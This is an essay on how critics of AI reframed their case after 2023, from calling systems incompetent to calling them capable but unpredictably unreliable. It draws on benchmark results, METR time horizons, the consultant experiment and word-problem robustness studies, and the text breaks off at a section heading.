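# From "stupid" to "unpredictably unreliable": how critics of brittle AI revised their case after 2023

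## What did critics mean by calling AI stupid, and why did the word stop fitting?

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that its danger lies in incompetence. Until about 2023, they usually argued that AI systems were generally bad at their work and that people used them anyway. This was the earlier critique. Then language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at a wide range of work, and many critics changed their argument. Their restated critique is that the systems are competent on average but uneven, sometimes confidently wrong, and prone to fail without warning. Both critiques are about brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when its input or setting changes in a way that would not trouble a person. A rival worry, common among researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make systems pursue the aims their makers intend),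 is that systems will be too capable to control.

A language model is a program that continues text. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* puts the number at about 175 billion for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers first train the network on web pages, books and transcripts. At each step the network receives a stretch of text without its last word and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual last word more probable. After "the kettle began to", a trained model gives "boil" a high probability and "apologise" a very low one.

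This produces a model that imitates text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. Paid workers compare several answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the workers prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in both fields but says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. For example, it might run a program, read the error message, edit the code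 and try again.

### The earlier critique

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, made the classic statement of the earlier critique in 2015, the year of his popular book *The Master Algorithm*. His department quoted him that April as saying that the problem with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, 2015). The joke is that machines are incompetent and people have handed them decisions anyway. Both parts matter, because a stupid machine that nobody relies on does little harm. Gilbey (2015), reviewing the book, listed some of the decisions: which card payments look fraudulent, which advertisements to show to whom, and whether a person's way of walking around a station suggests a terrorist threat.

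Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* reports Domingos's view that computers already make many decisions for people, and that people are better off if those computers are smarter. He also saw no reason why anyone would build machines with goals of their own.

*Rebooting AI* (2019), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argued that the AI of the day was narrow: it drew statistical patterns from large collections of data and had little grasp of the world behind them. Turck's *AI's Trust Problem* cites their observation that robots still struggled with doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot kept running into parked emergency vehicles. They wrote that worrying about superintelligence in those conditions was like worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done more good. Marcus and Davis wanted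 a different design, whereas Domingos wanted smarter machines. Leigh Bureau's publicity summary, *Rebooting AI*, describes that design as giving machines common sense and deep understanding instead of relying on statistics and ever more data.

The book also describes some mistakes that people make about AI, such as reading human understanding into a machine's behaviour and taking success on an easy problem for progress on a hard one. Another, which Marcus and Davis call the robustness gap, is to assume that a system that works some of the time will, with a little more effort, work all of the time. This part of the book has held up best because it applies as well to a brilliant system that usually works as to a stupid one. A much smarter machine would have resolved Domingos's complaint, but Marcus and Davis could still have asked whether it was robust.

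They finished the text in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of current models, so their evidence comes from an older generation of systems.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

"Stupid" was still a fair word for AI in 2021. That year OpenAI gave a language model arithmetic word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, and the model scored 55%. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the researchers were elated.

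OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Mint reports that the company's top model that year easily solved the same grade-school problems and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. An otherwise sceptical essay in The Yale Review lists such medals among the systems' achievements.

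Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a benchmark of much harder problems called FrontierMath, with the hardest in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the best Tier 4 score in early 2026 at 38%, for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which was a reason to distrust the score. But the model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the ones Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

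By September the tier was no longer useful as a test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its new flagship model, claims a score of 98%. Epoch had corrected errors in the problem set since the earlier score, so the two are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction accounts for a gap of that size. A few days later the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), reported that Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. AI models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, which shows ability but not how often the same model would solve the same problem again. The case against "stupid" does not depend on OpenAI's further claim, which Mint repeats as settled, that an unreleased model solved one of the Millennium Prize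 Problems, a short list of famous open questions.

Mathematics flatters these systems, because its answers are right or wrong and training can exploit that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures something nearer to paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results,

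p = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a)),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are constants fitted to that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half. It measures the difficulty of the task in human hours, and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. METR also publishes a horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter.

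GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. The task suite changed between these estimates, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

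The margins of error are wide. For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contains few very long tasks, and since May METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 systems with a more flexible curve and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress on METR's chart less significant, but it does not affect the rise since GPT-5, all of which lies in the range where human time tracks AI difficulty well.

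*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

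A critic could fairly reply that these are all tidy tests, but figures from real work now exist too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the company's data much less favourably. He calculates that if 80% success is required, the agents can manage tasks of only about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure in their favour.

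Both readings can be right. The agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so they sometimes fail at a short task yet complete nearly half of those that are ten times as long. People wouldn't call a colleague with that record stupid, but they would still supervise him. The other half of Domingos's joke, that computers have already taken over the world, has become truer. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

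### Average ability and the pattern of failures

The record bears on a claim about average performance. Nearly every benchmark reports accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. The Yale Review points out that accuracy alone reveals nothing about how a system handles small variations on the same questions. Overall accuracy is an average of the system's accuracy on each kind of task, weighted by that kind's share of the work, so very different sets of accuracies can produce the same overall figure.

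Suppose two systems each read 1,000 invoices and get 90% right. The first fails on all 100 handwritten invoices and reads every printed one correctly. The second also gets 100 wrong, but nothing marks which ones. A clerk can remove all of the first system's errors by processing the 100 handwritten invoices by hand. If the clerk instead checks 100 of the second system's invoices, they will find about 10 errors and leave about 90. To catch them all, the clerk must check all 1,000, so the system saves very little work.

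The difference grows when each step depends on the last, as it does for agents. On a twenty-step job that fails if any step is wrong, the second system would succeed about 12% of the time (0.9^20) if it got each step right 90% of the time and its errors were independent. The first system would succeed every time, provided it could do every kind of step involved.

So a rising average can refute the charge of general incompetence without answering a complaint about the pattern of failures. If the second system improves to 95%, it makes 50 errors instead of 100, but the clerk still doesn't know where they are. The two criticisms are still related, because higher accuracy makes unpredictable failures rarer and less harmful long before it makes them predictable. At 99% per step, the second system finishes the twenty-step job about 82% of the time, and a system that was never wrong would have no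 pattern of failures to criticize.

The first system's advantage also depends on the clerk knowing that it has trouble with handwriting. Until someone notices this, its errors look as random as the other system's. Real models fall somewhere between the two. METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are like the handwritten invoices only if the user can recognise them in advance, and knowing how long a task takes doesn't help with that.

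OpenAI's figures put its own agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An engineer can use those rates to decide to delegate the monitoring and write the serving code herself, but she still cannot predict which monitoring jobs will be among the roughly one in five that fail.

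## What do the critics claim now, and who claims it?

Critics now focus on the problem of an engineer who can't tell which of the jobs she delegates to AI will fail. Several critics restated their complaint between 2023 and 2026, and all of them granted that the systems do impressive things. They differ over what is still missing and what people should do about it. Other critics didn't restate their case, because they don't accept that the systems have any intelligence, even an uneven kind.

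### The restatements, 2023 to 2026

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who has spent years trying to teach machines common sense, the unspoken knowledge of how objects and people behave. In her 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, she described three questions that GPT-4, then the newest model, got wrong. When asked how long thirty pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, GPT-4 answered thirty hours, as if clothes dried one after another. To measure six litres with a twelve-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it proposed an elaborate series of pours instead of filling the smaller jug. It also answered that a cyclist would very probably get a flat tyre on a bridge suspended over nails and broken glass.

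Choi granted that AI had passed the bar exam and beaten a world-class Go player, and that larger models pick up more commonsense knowledge. But she denied that this amounts to robust common sense. Developers could fix each failure on a riddle by adding similar examples to the training data, yet people get the answers right without that practice. She argued that models fall short because they learn about the world only as a by-product of predicting words, whereas children form hypotheses and test them. She wanted new training methods and open collections of commonsense facts and norms that anyone could inspect and correct.

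On stage she called the odd failures an unavoidable side effect of brute-force scale. When her interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked a few minutes later whether she was sure, she said that nobody yet knew whether scale alone would be enough. Her evidence supports only the second statement, because three riddles can show that GPT-4 lacked something in 2023 but not that every larger model must lack it too.

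In *Commonsense AI*, the abstract of an earlier talk, Choi described common sense as "trivial for humans, but mysteriously hard for machines". Her critique then was that machines lacked a basic faculty. By 2023 she had added a contrast with their exam results, which make the gap more dangerous because a pass in the bar exam hides a failure to understand everyday things such as laundry.

Gary Marcus, co-author of *Rebooting AI*, testified to a United States Senate subcommittee in May 2023 alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told the senators that some genies were already out of the bottle, but that no machine could really improve itself and none was really self-aware (*Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*). His claim about self-improvement is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents do some of the company's research, though they are still well short of improving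 themselves unaided.

Marcus's articles for Scientific American show how his argument changed. Before ChatGPT appeared, he complained that the newest systems, including DeepMind's Gato, were stuck on the same old problems. In a later article, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he granted that such systems sounded astonishingly human, but called them unreliable and warned of an avalanche of misinformation. This later complaint depends on AI having progressed, because false text does more damage when it reads well. By 2025 he was also citing alignment researchers' findings.

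Choi said little about why a machine's failures should be harder to guard against than a person's. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders took up that question in January 2025 in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They begin with the safeguards people have developed against their own errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery, and they count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

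These safeguards work because human errors have a pattern. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and they make more when they are tired. Mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and people often admit when they don't know an answer. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors don't follow this pattern. They come at seemingly random times and on any topic, in the same confident tone as true statements, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Schneier and Sanders concede that models can do many tasks that used to require people. They think AI errors differ from human ones in how weird they are, not in how often they happen or how bad they are.

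Taken literally, the claim by Schneier and Sanders that errors fall evenly on all topics contradicts the idea of a jagged capability profile, which has gaps in particular places, even if nobody has found them yet. The evidence so far favours jaggedness, since the success rates of OpenAI's agents vary widely with the kind of work and METR's GPT-5 agent failed some tasks on every attempt. So errors do cluster, but people often can't predict where. Schneier and Sanders need only that weaker claim for their argument about safeguards.

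The distinction matters for one of their remedies. Models don't get annoyed by repetition, so the authors suggest asking the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two answers out of three will be wrong only about 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if it gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, a majority vote will still be wrong on 10% of them.

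They also suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. But they admit that people share some of the models' odd behaviour. Small changes in wording also sway people answering opinion polls, and pretending to be someone else can get people, as well as models, to break their rules.

By 2026 critics were conceding more. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist with more than thirty years in AI research, gave the Michael Faraday Prize Lecture that February. The Royal Society's announcement of the lecture, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), calls current systems remarkable, but also hopelessly inconsistent, unable to tell what is true, and unaware of the limits of their knowledge.

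Wooldridge stressed that he was not attacking AI, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). He said the systems achieve things most people can't, but fail in surprising and unpredictable ways. He denied that they have rational intelligence, which would require them to hold consistent beliefs and revise those beliefs sensibly in light of new information. He also contrasted them with what he called algorithmic intelligence, in which a computer works out a precise, reliable answer to a well-defined problem. Marcus and Davis had compared the AI of 2019 with a person's grasp of the world. Wooldridge added a comparison with ordinary software, and by that standard a pocket calculator is better than ChatGPT at arithmetic.

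About three weeks later, Wooldridge gave a much darker interview, RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), in which he predicts a major disaster because companies are rushing products to market. The examples include a lethal software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. RNZ traces the danger to answers that swing from highly accurate to completely fabricated, but this doesn't fully explain the examples. A self-driving car can crash without fabricating an answer, and if the airline breach is an attack, the AI would have to work well to carry it out. Wooldridge isn't predicting a machine takeover. In another interview, Johnathan Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, he argues that existential risk has crowded out more pressing conversations about AI.

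Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute concedes in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that AI has helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and that it can replace human intelligence in some domains. But she denies that it understands language as people do, or that it is consistent. She writes that the systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't".

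One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit small. The answer is 190, and the size of the kiwis doesn't affect it. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem included irrelevant details of this kind. Their result is better evidence than a riddle because each altered problem can be compared with its original, though the models in that study are now old.

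Mitchell also explains why good test scores can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. In 2018 researchers found that an image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. People who design exams for humans also assume that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. Even a fair test measures tasks, but a job also requires seeing how they fit together. Here Mitchell draws on the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have also tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

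Her claim that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work have risen along with the benchmarks, though they also show the unevenness she describes. Her remedy is to study AI with the same discipline as researchers who study babies and animals, who spend years learning to design control experiments. She admits that she and her colleagues are still struggling to achieve this.

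### The argument in premises

No single critic sets the whole case out in order, but together their statements support this argument:

1. The systems' abilities are uneven, so success at one task does not predict success at another that looks similar to a person.
2. The systems state errors as confidently as truths.
3. Nothing marks the moment when they fail.
4. People deploy the systems on the strength of their best results.
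5. Therefore serious harm follows.

All four premises are empirical. Anyone with access to a model can test the first three, and even developers accept the first. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google DeepMind researchers, describes frontier models as jagged. Premise 4 is about people, so evidence for it has to come from how firms and public bodies choose and use their software.

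Premise 3 is a much stronger claim than premise 2, though the two are easy to confuse, because it denies that there is any warning of a failure. If a model stated everything in the same flat tone but failed only on handwritten invoices, premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false, because the handwriting would be a warning. A separate confidence score or disagreement between repeated answers could also provide a warning.

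Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. It also needs the assumption that nobody catches enough of the failures in time, and that some of the work is important enough for the rest to matter. Expected harm is roughly

H = N · f · (1 − c) · d,

where N is the number of uses, f is the rate of failure, c is the share of failures that someone catches, and d is the average damage from a failure that gets through. Premise 1 suggests that f will be higher in real use than in a demonstration. Premises 2 and 3 suggest that c will be low, and premise 4 that N and d will be high.

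The formula shows why critics can accept that models are improving and still expect more harm. For example, an office might give a model 1,000 cases a day. If the model fails on 5% of them and staff catch 80% of those failures, 10 get through. A better model might fail on only 1%. But if the office gives it 20,000 cases a day, and staff who have come to trust it catch only half of its failures, 100 get through. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the better model would do less harm. To find out which happens in practice, someone would have to measure c, and none of the critics here gives a figure for it.

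Wooldridge comes close to asserting the whole argument, but only when his lecture and interview are combined. Choi asserts the first premise and, by calling the failures random, something like the third. She says little about confidence and discusses deployment mainly through an imagined AI lawyer. Schneier and Sanders assert the second and third premises and reject the usual form of the first. They say that society is adopting AI rapidly, but they don't say that its best results are the reason. Mitchell supports all four premises, though she is more interested in what people can trust AI to do than in any particular disaster. Marcus's warning about misinformation hardly depends on the argument, because a propagandist who wants false articles doesn't care whether the model is reliable.

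Mitchell and Wooldridge also support premise 4 in different ways. Mitchell thinks benchmarks mislead people about what the systems can do. If she is right, better tests would help. Wooldridge blames commercial pressure. A company in a hurry may know about the weakness and release the product anyway, and no test will prevent that unless somebody can act on the result.

### Critics who did not restate

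Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the first premise because they think it concedes too much. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they call "AI" a marketing term and divide what companies sell under that name into five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying inputs, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. In their view, there is no single thing called intelligence that these products have in uneven amounts.

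Bender's reasons come from linguistics. A language has form (the words and their order) and meaning, and she argues in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) that models manipulate only the form. Readers supply the meaning by reflex because they are used to text that somebody wrote to say something. According to El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she still held in November 2026 that there is no mind behind the text. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that a system makes "mistakes", and hold that performing a task flawlessly would not make it intelligent.

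No benchmark score can count against the view of meaning held by critics such as Bender and Inie, so they have never had to revise it as scores rose. But that view doesn't help users predict which tasks a model will fail. It also doesn't prevent anyone from measuring failures. Bender and Inie themselves write of inaccurate output, and a researcher can count inaccurate outputs without deciding whether a mind produced them.

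Bender also objects that the very idea of intelligence is that people can be ranked on a single property, an idea she calls racist and eugenicist in a passage quoted by New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, "The AI Con"*. This objection weakens the restated critique less than it might seem to, because describing a system's abilities as jagged already implies that a single score can't capture them.

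Their account of harm does not depend on any of this. Someone oversells an automated system, people believe the pitch and use the system, and somebody gets hurt. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief that cited legal precedents he had found with ChatGPT. The opposing lawyers could not find some of the cases, and the court fined him. That story also fits the restated critique, because the false citations looked just like real ones, but other cases in the book do not. In August 2020, after the pandemic had kept British students from sitting their A-level exams, an algorithm calculated their grades partly from the results of earlier students at the same school. The authorities withdrew the grades after large protests. Such an algorithm can work as its designers intended and still treat a good student at a weak school unfairly.

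Bender and Hanna also replace premise 4. They argue that people trust these products because of the fluent language and the sales talk, not because of the products' best results. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype* summarizes the book as saying that text that reads like an expert's makes it seem that machines are about to provide medical diagnoses and personal tutoring. The two explanations make different predictions. If fluency misleads people, they will overtrust a fluent system even after seeing poor test results, whereas if impressive results mislead them, poor results should make them more careful.

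The authors accept some uses of machine learning, such as modern spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention. For other uses, they recommend what they call strategic refusal. GeekWire reports that they cite the Writers Guild of America and National Nurses United as praiseworthy examples of organised resistance, and praise contract terms that let workers refuse to work with synthetic media.

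| | Earlier critique | Restated critique | Bender and Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the system? | It lacks common sense and understanding | It is able, but fails unpredictably and with confidence | It is automation that companies sell as a mind |
| What evidence counts? | Failure at things any person can do | Different results on near-identical tasks, confident errors, failures without warning | Cases in which people relied on an oversold product and someone got hurt |
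| What would fix it? | Smarter machines (Domingos) or a different design (Marcus and Davis) | Better tests, new ways to catch errors and limits on use; for Choi, new training methods | Refusal, union contracts and narrow, well-tested tools |

The critics have changed their remedies more than their diagnosis. The earlier critics wanted engineers to build something better, as Choi still did in 2023. Most of the later proposals are for the people who test, buy and supervise AI. Bender and Hanna had less to change, since they had always blamed people.

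Bender and Hanna are also the critics most hostile to alignment researchers. Bender told El Español that those who say AI will kill everyone and those who say it will solve every problem are telling the same story, in which an all-powerful machine is inevitable and imminent. She called this a fantasy that helps companies sell their products. In November 2026, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, still referred to "AI safety" grifters. This part of their case has aged worst. A company can profit from calling its product dangerously powerful and still be right. Nobody has built an all-powerful machine, but talk of powerful ones was easier to dismiss as advertising in late 2024, when Bender and Hanna were writing their book, than after models had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

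## How uneven are the abilities of current models?

The restated critique starts from the premise that models have jagged capability profiles, meaning that a model can perform very differently on tasks that look alike to a person. It is unsurprising that a model does better at addition than at calculus, because people do too. The surprising cases are those in which a model does well at something people find hard but badly at something they find easy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who became interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2025, gives an example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. In late 2024, she writes, the best models answered about half the questions on a PhD-level test but struggled to say whether the lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

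Critics borrowed the word "jagged" from people who build AI or encourage its use. Toner traces it to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who writes about practical uses of AI, and says that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also popularised it. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans credits Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which Mitchell later used as the title of her essay. So critics and developers agree that the unevenness exists, but disagree about how much it matters and how long it will last.

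### The consultant experiment

Mollick's phrase was "jagged technological frontier". It comes from a 2023 experiment that was not published in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which helped design the tasks and employed three of the authors. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts.

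About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps that included listing ideas and drafting a press release. Graders gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 when consultants had no AI and 5.7 to 5.9 when they had GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last step in about a quarter less time. The weaker consultants gained the most. Some of the improvement may have been polish that impressed general business graders, because the gain was 12 to 14% when evaluators with experience of footwear design scored the shoe ideas for creativity alone, compared with 30 to 34% for overall quality in the main analysis.

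The other half received a spreadsheet of a company's sales and notes from interviews with its staff, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the instruction. The difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. People with AI also finished sooner. Graders who didn't know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong, so a manager couldn't have picked out the wrong ones by how well they read.

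Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted the tasks through several rounds of pretests until one set lay inside GPT-4's abilities and the other outside them. Because they selected the tasks this way, the result shows that ordinary consulting includes tasks on which AI makes capable people perform worse, but not how common those tasks are. The study included only one such task and used the GPT-4 of April 2023. A current model might well find the detail in the interviews.

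### Does one irrelevant detail still mislead a model?

A sharper test is to change an irrelevant detail in a problem that a model can solve. Mitchell's example of Oliver and his kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, an Apple study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues that first appeared in October 2024. The researchers turned 100 problems from a popular set of grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They then made another set by adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

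One math problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over several days and mentioned that five of them were small. OpenAI's o1-mini worked out how many he picked each day but then subtracted the five small ones, and answered 185 instead of 190. Another problem asked for the total cost of some school supplies at current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The stronger o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

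| Model | Accuracy on the templates | With an irrelevant clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Four of these five models score within seven points of each other on the plain templates. Adding the extra clause widens the gap between them to as much as 47 points, a large difference in robustness that the standard score did not show. The strongest models' scores also fell the least, which suggests that the weakness shrinks as models improve.

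Mirzadeh and colleagues offered a broader hypothesis, that the models don't reason at all but copy the steps of similar solutions in their training data. As evidence they cited the models' tendency to multiply whenever a question mentions a discount. But textbook problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and the researchers themselves suggested that the training data contained only the information needed for each answer. A pupil taught with such problems might also learn to use every number. Some of the altered questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader could take that to mean only the food that's left.

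The study also reported that accuracy fell when only the names and numbers changed, but this claim has held up less well. The researchers conceded that the drop would not be significant under a different, reasonable statistical test. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 models with publicly downloadable parameters and found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the new problems used larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had denied, so some models may have failed because the arithmetic was harder. Neither objection applies to the much larger drops in the table, which compare templates with and without the extra clause.

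An irrelevant clause still lowers later models' scores. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four useless details to school math problems in Bangla and concluded that neither of the best two models it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, was robust to them. In *DAGGER* (2026), also on Bangla problems, one small model's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length did much better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they needed about five times as much text. Bangla probably makes the problems harder for models that learned mostly from other languages, so these figures may overstate the weakness in English.

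*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) repeated the Apple test in September with better controls. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write new misleading clauses and compared them with neutral filler of the same length. Filler without digits made no measurable difference, so the length of the problem doesn't explain the errors. Filler that contained a number lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, and the misleading clauses lowered them by about 10. A stray number therefore seems to account for at least half of the drop, and the misleading meaning of the clause for the rest.

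A ten-point drop is far smaller than the drops of 2024, although the tests are too different to show a trend. It is still a large drop for a sentence that most readers would skip to cause. The original figures are weak evidence about a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and anyone who wants to cite the problem about Oliver's kiwis against it would need to run the test again.

### Measuring a whole profile

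Pairs of problems reveal gaps one at a time, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to map all of a model's abilities at once. Gary Marcus co-wrote it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher on AI risk. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results, and adapts the theory's tests for machines. A model can score up to 10 points on each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

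| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories, without fabrication | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's abilities are more even than GPT-4's by one measure but less even by two others. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one. But the gap between the best and worst ability grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average, rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The scale also understates the strongest abilities. A full score in mathematics requires only the skill of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5, which already has full marks, could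 not score higher even with the skill to win an Olympiad medal.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the total, an ordinary average, lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would instead give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because it can't store new long-term memories. That score would be too harsh for someone who wants a document translated, which requires no such memory, but about right for someone who wants a colleague who learns the job.

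*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared newer models and found that they had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models highest. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Planning was among the weakest, as was object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

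Better models kept the same weak spots, which counts against the hope that general progress evens things out. But the finding also counts against the critics, because people can learn about and plan around a weakness that every system shares, much as the clerk in the earlier example could set aside the handwritten invoices. Broad profiles like these show that abilities are uneven, but they don't establish the critics' premise about tasks that look alike. The kiwi problem is better evidence for that premise because both versions test the same ability.

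### Why abilities are uneven

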